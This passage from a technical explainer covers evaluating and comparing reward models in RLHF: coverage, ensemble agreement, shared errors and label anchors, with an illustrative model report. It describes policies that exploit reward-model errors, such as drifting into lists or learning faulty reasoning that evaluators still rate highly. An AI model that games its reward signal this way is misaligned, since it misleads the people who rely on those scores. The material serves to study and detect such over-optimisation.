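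A small scoring error can produce the last row. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ implies that $x$ makes up half of all outputs when it scores $9.2\beta$ above the other responses. With $\beta = 0.05$, a value that published training runs have used, this lead is 0.46 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 61% chance that a labeller would prefer $x$ to an ordinary response. Real training may stop well short of the formula's optimum, but the error needed is small enough to go unnoticed on a test set.

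Actual training runs also go well past 3.9 nats. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of their runs stayed below 150 nats, and they cut off the plots of the others at that point. Their best-of-$n$ experiments stopped at $n = 12{,}500$, or about 8.4 nats, and took around 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. They calculated KL differently for the two methods, so the scales aren't strictly comparable. But a policy even 100 nats from the reference model has a $K$ of at least $10^{43}$, and any bound based on reference samples would be useless.

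The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same risk for training overlap. Ackermann and colleagues treat the resulting over-optimisation as covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs after fitting.

### How far reward models diverge in practice

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models in groups of 25 with nearly equal accuracy on held-out data. These models still illustrate the difference between the two methods well. The table shows the results when the 770-million-parameter models selected summaries of Reddit posts. The score gap is the difference between the score the selecting model gave its own picks and the average score those picks got from models with other pretraining seeds.

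| Candidates | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different seeds | Score gap, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 78% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 79% | 62% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 65% | 39% | 0.42 |
| 64 | 55% | 26% | 0.56 |

Models with different seeds disagreed on 22% of pairs at $n = 2$, before selection had moved the outputs far from the reference model. Two models that are each wrong on 31% of pairs can be wrong on different pairs, so equal accuracy doesn't imply agreement. The company should therefore measure how often A and B agree with each other, not just how often each agrees with the labels.

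The score gap and the improvement both grow with $n$. At every $n$ from 2 to 64, the improvement as scored by the models with other seeds was between 74% and 76% of the improvement as scored by the selecting model. Bell-shaped scores with a within-prompt correlation of about 0.75 on reference samples should produce this pattern. So for best-of-$n$, agreement on reference samples predicted the later disagreement quite well.

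Reinforcement learning did not follow this pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from the policy every 2,000 training steps, and these samples showed the growing disagreement described at the start. Reference samples would therefore have overstated the agreement. The researchers also scored the finished policies with a much larger reward model trained on the same data. For policies trained on the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average score from −0.40 to −1.78.

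In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with far more reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. To test best-of-$n$, they had an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 SFT, write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of its picks was 0.87.

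They also used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Reward models that suited the training setup all raised it to around 60, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy did, or was trained on different kinds of prompts than PPO used. In those cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores brought little or no improvement, and rerunning PPO with a weaker KL penalty didn't help.

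Poor coverage would explain this split. In the best-of-16 test, every reward model chose from the same answers, whatever its origins. In PPO, the reward model influences which answers the policy writes later, so its behaviour on unfamiliar answers matters more. But Malik and colleagues didn't measure density ratios, and the cause could be something else, such as how widely a reward model spreads its scores. They advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than download the finished one. If B comes from a different base model than the assistant, the company has another reason for a trial run.

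### Distance in embedding space

Before trusting B's scores on the new responses from a trial run, the company might check how far those responses are from familiar text. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is a warning against relying on that check. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference data at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level is meant to keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then continued training each policy online against three small reward models. They measured unfamiliarity as the cosine distance between a response and the centre of the reward model's training data, using one reward model's internal features, and uncertainty as the standard deviation of the three reward models' scores.

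| Conservatism setting | Distance from training data | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | between the two | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

Responses from the most conservative policy were closest to the training data, but the reward models disagreed most about that policy. An analyst who used distance from the training data to check overlap would have ranked the three policies in the wrong order.

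The evidence is thin, covering only three settings, one model family and three reward models. The distances describe the policies before online training, but the disagreement comes from the online phase, and the policies may have changed in between. The paper's conclusion also describes conservative training as pushing responses away from the training data, but the measurements show the opposite.

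A small distance to a centre doesn't establish overlap, though a large one is a good reason to look more closely. If the training data consist of very short and very long answers, a medium-length answer could lie at the centre with no training example near it. The nearest-neighbour check described earlier would detect this problem, but it can miss other cases.

Scoring the responses with both reward models is more direct. The company can also search for the worst cases instead of relying on averages. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes a method that searches a large pool for the prompts and pairs of responses that best separate two reward models, then asks a judge which response is better. The number of judgements depends on how many cases the analyst keeps, not on the size of the pool. Because the method picks extreme cases,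 it can't estimate how often A and B disagree, but it can show what they disagree about.

### A model report

The company's report might look like the one below. All its results and sample sizes are illustrative, except the theoretical limits for best-of-16.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A and B agree to within 0.15 on how much the new policy improves on the reference model |
| Prompts | 1,000 drawn at random from this month's logs |
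| Reference samples | 64 answers per prompt |
| Best-of-16 samples | The 64 reference answers in four groups of 16, with B choosing one from each group |
| Reinforcement-learning samples | 4 answers per prompt from each of two checkpoints of a trial run on B |
| Scale | Scores minus the prompt's reference average, divided by the model's within-prompt standard deviation on reference answers |

The overlap figures compare each policy with the reference model. The uncovered share is the proportion of a policy's answers with a density ratio above 20.

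| Component | KL (nats) | $K$ | Uncovered share | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Best-of-16 | At most 1.8 | At most 16 | 0% | 0.86 |
| Early checkpoint | 4 | At least 55 | 64% | 0.80 |
| Late checkpoint | 12 | At least 160,000 | 97% | 0.52 |

| Component | Improvement according to A | Improvement according to B | Gap, with 95% interval |
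|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.09 ± 0.01 |
| Early checkpoint | 1.95 | 2.08 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Late checkpoint | 2.20 | 2.90 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |

The lower correlation for best-of-16 is expected. As in the earlier four-state example, selection leaves only high-scoring answers, whose scores vary less. If the scores are normally distributed, this alone would reduce a correlation of 0.95 among reference answers to about 0.86.

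The report's conclusion could read:

> The claim holds for best-of-16 and the early checkpoint but fails for the late checkpoint, where the improvement is 0.70 larger when measured by B than by A. The correlation of 0.95 on reference answers is almost no evidence about that checkpoint, because 97% of its answers are uncovered. We can use B for best-of-16 now. Before training past the early checkpoint, we should collect labels on the late checkpoint's answers, starting with those on which A and B differ most, and then retrain B. These results no longer apply if we retrain either reward model, raise $n$ or serve different kinds of prompts. They also don't show that users would prefer the new answers, since A and B may share errors.

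## Why two agreeing reward models can both be wrong

The company's report ended with a caveat that A and B may share errors, and even perfect evaluation overlap wouldn't remove it.

In the paper that introduced EPIC, Gleave and colleagues suggested clustering learned rewards by distance, since people can rarely compare a learned reward with the true one. They argued that a reward in a big cluster is more likely to be right, because several methods have converged on it, and that someone who inspects one model closely might extend some guarantees to others in its cluster. Their regret bound supports extending guarantees this way if $\mathcal{D}$ covers the relevant policies. It doesn't support trusting a cluster because it is large, which would require the models to make their mistakes independently.

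### Independent mistakes

Suppose five reward models each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and all five pick the same one. If their mistakes are independent, that answer is the better one with probability

$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5} \approx 98.6\%$$

If the five models always make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous, and the probability is still 70%.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied juries whose members all see the same, possibly misleading, evidence. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. For reward models, the evidence is the preference data. If the labels favor the worse answer on 10% of questions, a thousand models that learn those labels perfectly will agree with one another and be wrong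 on that 10%.

Several recent studies measure how far the errors of language-model judges are from independent. They convert the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $J$ judges into an effective number of judges, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

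*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using frontier models from different companies made little difference, as their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models from the same company. Between a frontier model and a small open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. *SynthAVE* (2026) did find a benefit from mixing model families, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but its 21 judge configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

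### Shared and model-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors a comparison between models can detect. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the simplest version of their model, the score from reward model $j$ is

$$r_j(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b_j(x) + c(x,y) + u_j(x,y)$$

The offset $b_j(x)$ is a harmless constant that each model can add to its scores for a prompt. The error $c$ is shared by all models, and the model-specific error $u_j$ is independent across models. Both errors average zero over the responses to each prompt.

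Once the offsets are gone, subtracting one model's score from another's leaves $u_1 - u_2$. The shared error has cancelled. Averaging the scores of $J$ models does the opposite, since it keeps all of $c$ and shrinks the variance of the model-specific part:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r_2)^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

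Here are two pairs of reward models, with errors and differences given as root mean squares:

| | Variance of $c$ | Variance of $u$ | Difference between the models | Error of each model | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Pair 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The models in pair 1 are five times closer together, but each is less accurate than either model in pair 2, and averaging them barely helps.

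### The identification limit

One might hope that a cleverer statistic could recover $c$ from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

$$(r^* + h) + b_j + (c - h) + u_j = r^* + b_j + c + u_j$$

The scores are exactly the same, so anything computed from them is the same too, although the true quality and the errors have changed.

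For example, suppose two models score three answers to one prompt:

| | Plain answer | Bulleted list | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Score from model 2 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| True quality if users like lists | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| True quality if users prefer plain answers | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The two rows of true quality differ by $h$, which takes the values 1, −1 and 0. If users like lists, neither model is wrong by more than 0.1. If they prefer plain answers, both models overrate the list by 1 and underrate the plain answer by about as much. The correlation between the models is 0.985 in both cases. Training on either model would produce lists, which would lower true quality by a point per answer if users prefer plain ones.

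Adding more models would not help, because the same $h$ is subtracted from every model's error. Better overlap would not help either, since the argument holds for any set of responses. Solving the problem requires either information from outside the models or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

### Searching among candidates

Shared error does more damage when a system searches for high scores. In best-of-$n$ selection by the models' average score, the winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the $n$ candidates. If the average error has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance $v$, Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from the prompt's offset,

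$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

Overstatement is how far the winner's score exceeds its true quality, and regret is how far its quality falls short of the best candidate's.

If the shared and model-specific errors each have variance 0.25, the bound on overstatement with $n = 16$ candidates is 1.67 for one model, 1.29 for five and 1.18 for infinitely many. Removing all the model-specific error therefore lowers the bound by less than a third. Going from 16 to 256 candidates raises it by 41%, however many models there are.

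These are upper limits, and often loose ones. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with bell-shaped errors, average regret never exceeded 12% of its bound. But the limits can fail if the condition on the tails isn't met. Suppose the models overrate one response in 10,000 by 5 points and are otherwise almost exactly right. The error variance is only 0.0025, so the formula would limit the expected largest error among 10,000 candidates to 0.21. But a search that large has a 63% chance of drawing the overrated response, so the expected largest error is actually about 3.2. Afrin and Shihab also warn that repeated policy training can break the condition by moving the policy to places where the models' calibration fails.

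The audits of real reward models used five small ones from three model families. When a held-out reward model stood in for true quality, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. A single model overstated the quality of the top-scoring answer out of 32 by 1.19 for one answer-writing model and 1.27 for another. The panel reduced these overstatements to 0.80 and 0.69. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

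Another audit used 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. The average of all five reward models selected a correct answer on 10% of the problems and missed an available correct answer on another 27%. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No alternative to a plain average, such as using the lowest of the five scores, was reliably better at selecting correct answers. The test was small, and its conditions were unusual because the model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right.

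### How models come to share errors

We should expect reward models to share errors when training overlap fails. If the labels don't cover some kind of response, something other than the labels determines its score, often something all the models share.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour lists. Yet when they trained policies on five reward models separately, three of the policies ended up writing lists about half the time, as did a policy trained on the average of all five. Their explanation is that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad training examples but too little far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

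A common pretrained base is another source. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model and found that disagreement among the members was a poor guide to their errors, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspected that the members were too similar because they had the same starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues could test this with their five pretraining seeds. They used ensembles of their largest reward models to choose among candidate summaries, and counted how often the choice beat the starting policy's output:

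| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. After reinforcement learning, a separate language model not trained on that data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

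Base models from different developers give reward models different biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Among one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. In the paper's own training runs, mitigating this difference took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

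Shared base models weaken the clustering argument. If eight of ten reward models are built on Llama, the largest cluster may just be the Llama models, and its size would reflect Llama's popularity.

Training against several evaluators doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a policy whose accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell, while its score from an ensemble of evaluators kept rising. The policy had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly.

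### Agreement as a screen, labels as the test

Checking agreement is still useful because disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong. If two models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one has the order wrong. If their scores differ by $d$ on a common scale, at least one is off by $d/2$ or more. A team can find such cases without human labels and use them to reject a reward model or hold back a policy.

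Labels on the disputed answers show which model is wrong, but they can't reveal an error that the models share. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to a random sample of the target policy's answers, including ones the models agree on.

Landesberg and Narayan propose calibrating the scores against trusted labels, then testing whether the average difference between label and score is still zero on a sample of the target policy's answers. Suppose both models overrate lists by 1 compared with other answers. Lists make up 8% of the reference answers, and calibration has brought the average error on those answers to zero. If half of the policy's answers are lists, the average error on them is $0.50 - 0.08 = 0.42$. With a standard deviation of 0.7 for individual errors, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.07, so the average error is six standard errors from zero. Another 100 labels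 on reference answers would probably not reveal the problem. If the scores fail the test, Landesberg and Narayan advise recalibrating or making no claim about the policy's absolute score.

Errors can also cancel out in an average, so it helps to repeat the test separately on groups such as lists, long answers and the highest-scoring answers.

A few dozen labels can expose a large shared error and help with repairs, but ruling out a small shared error takes many more. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) moved language-model judges to new subject areas and got the best results in its comparison by adjusting their confidence with 16 labels from the new area, but its formal guarantee needed far more labels. With 80 pairs of answers, Afrin and Shihab's guarantee on search error was no better than the limit set by the range of the scores, and they estimate that a useful guarantee would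 take about 100,000 pairs.

### Two anchors

All of this assumes the trusted labels are right. Suppose the label, or anchor, is the true quality plus noise $\eta$ with variance $\tau^2$. Each model's apparent error is then $e - \eta$. Because $\eta$ is the same for every model, it looks exactly like a shared error and adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent variance of the average error.

Label errors may have inflated the correlations between frontier judges reported by Hossain and colleagues. If 4% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, and each judge independently made real mistakes on 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46 even though their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their ten open-weight judges.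 But those judges were only 63% accurate, so label errors made up a much smaller share of their apparent mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two anchors with separate noise, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Measure the average model error against each anchor, then multiply the two measurements instead of squaring one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] - \mathbb{E}[e\,\eta_1] - \mathbb{E}[e\,\eta_2] + \mathbb{E}[\eta_1\eta_2]$$

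If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the models' errors, the last three terms are zero, leaving only the true error variance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and anchor noise of variance 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

The independence assumption is hard to meet with learned anchors. Suppose both anchors are reward models trained on the same preferences as the models under test, and all of them share an error $c$. Then $c$ cancels from both measurements, and the corrected estimate of shared error is zero. Independence also fails if the two anchors share a mistake that the models don't make, but in that case the mistake is counted as an error by the models.

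Using reward models from different families doesn't guarantee independence. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. They recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge. Most chat answers can't be checked exactly, so a team could instead pair ordinary labellers with specialists who look up each claim, though both groups may still prefer an answer that sounds confident.
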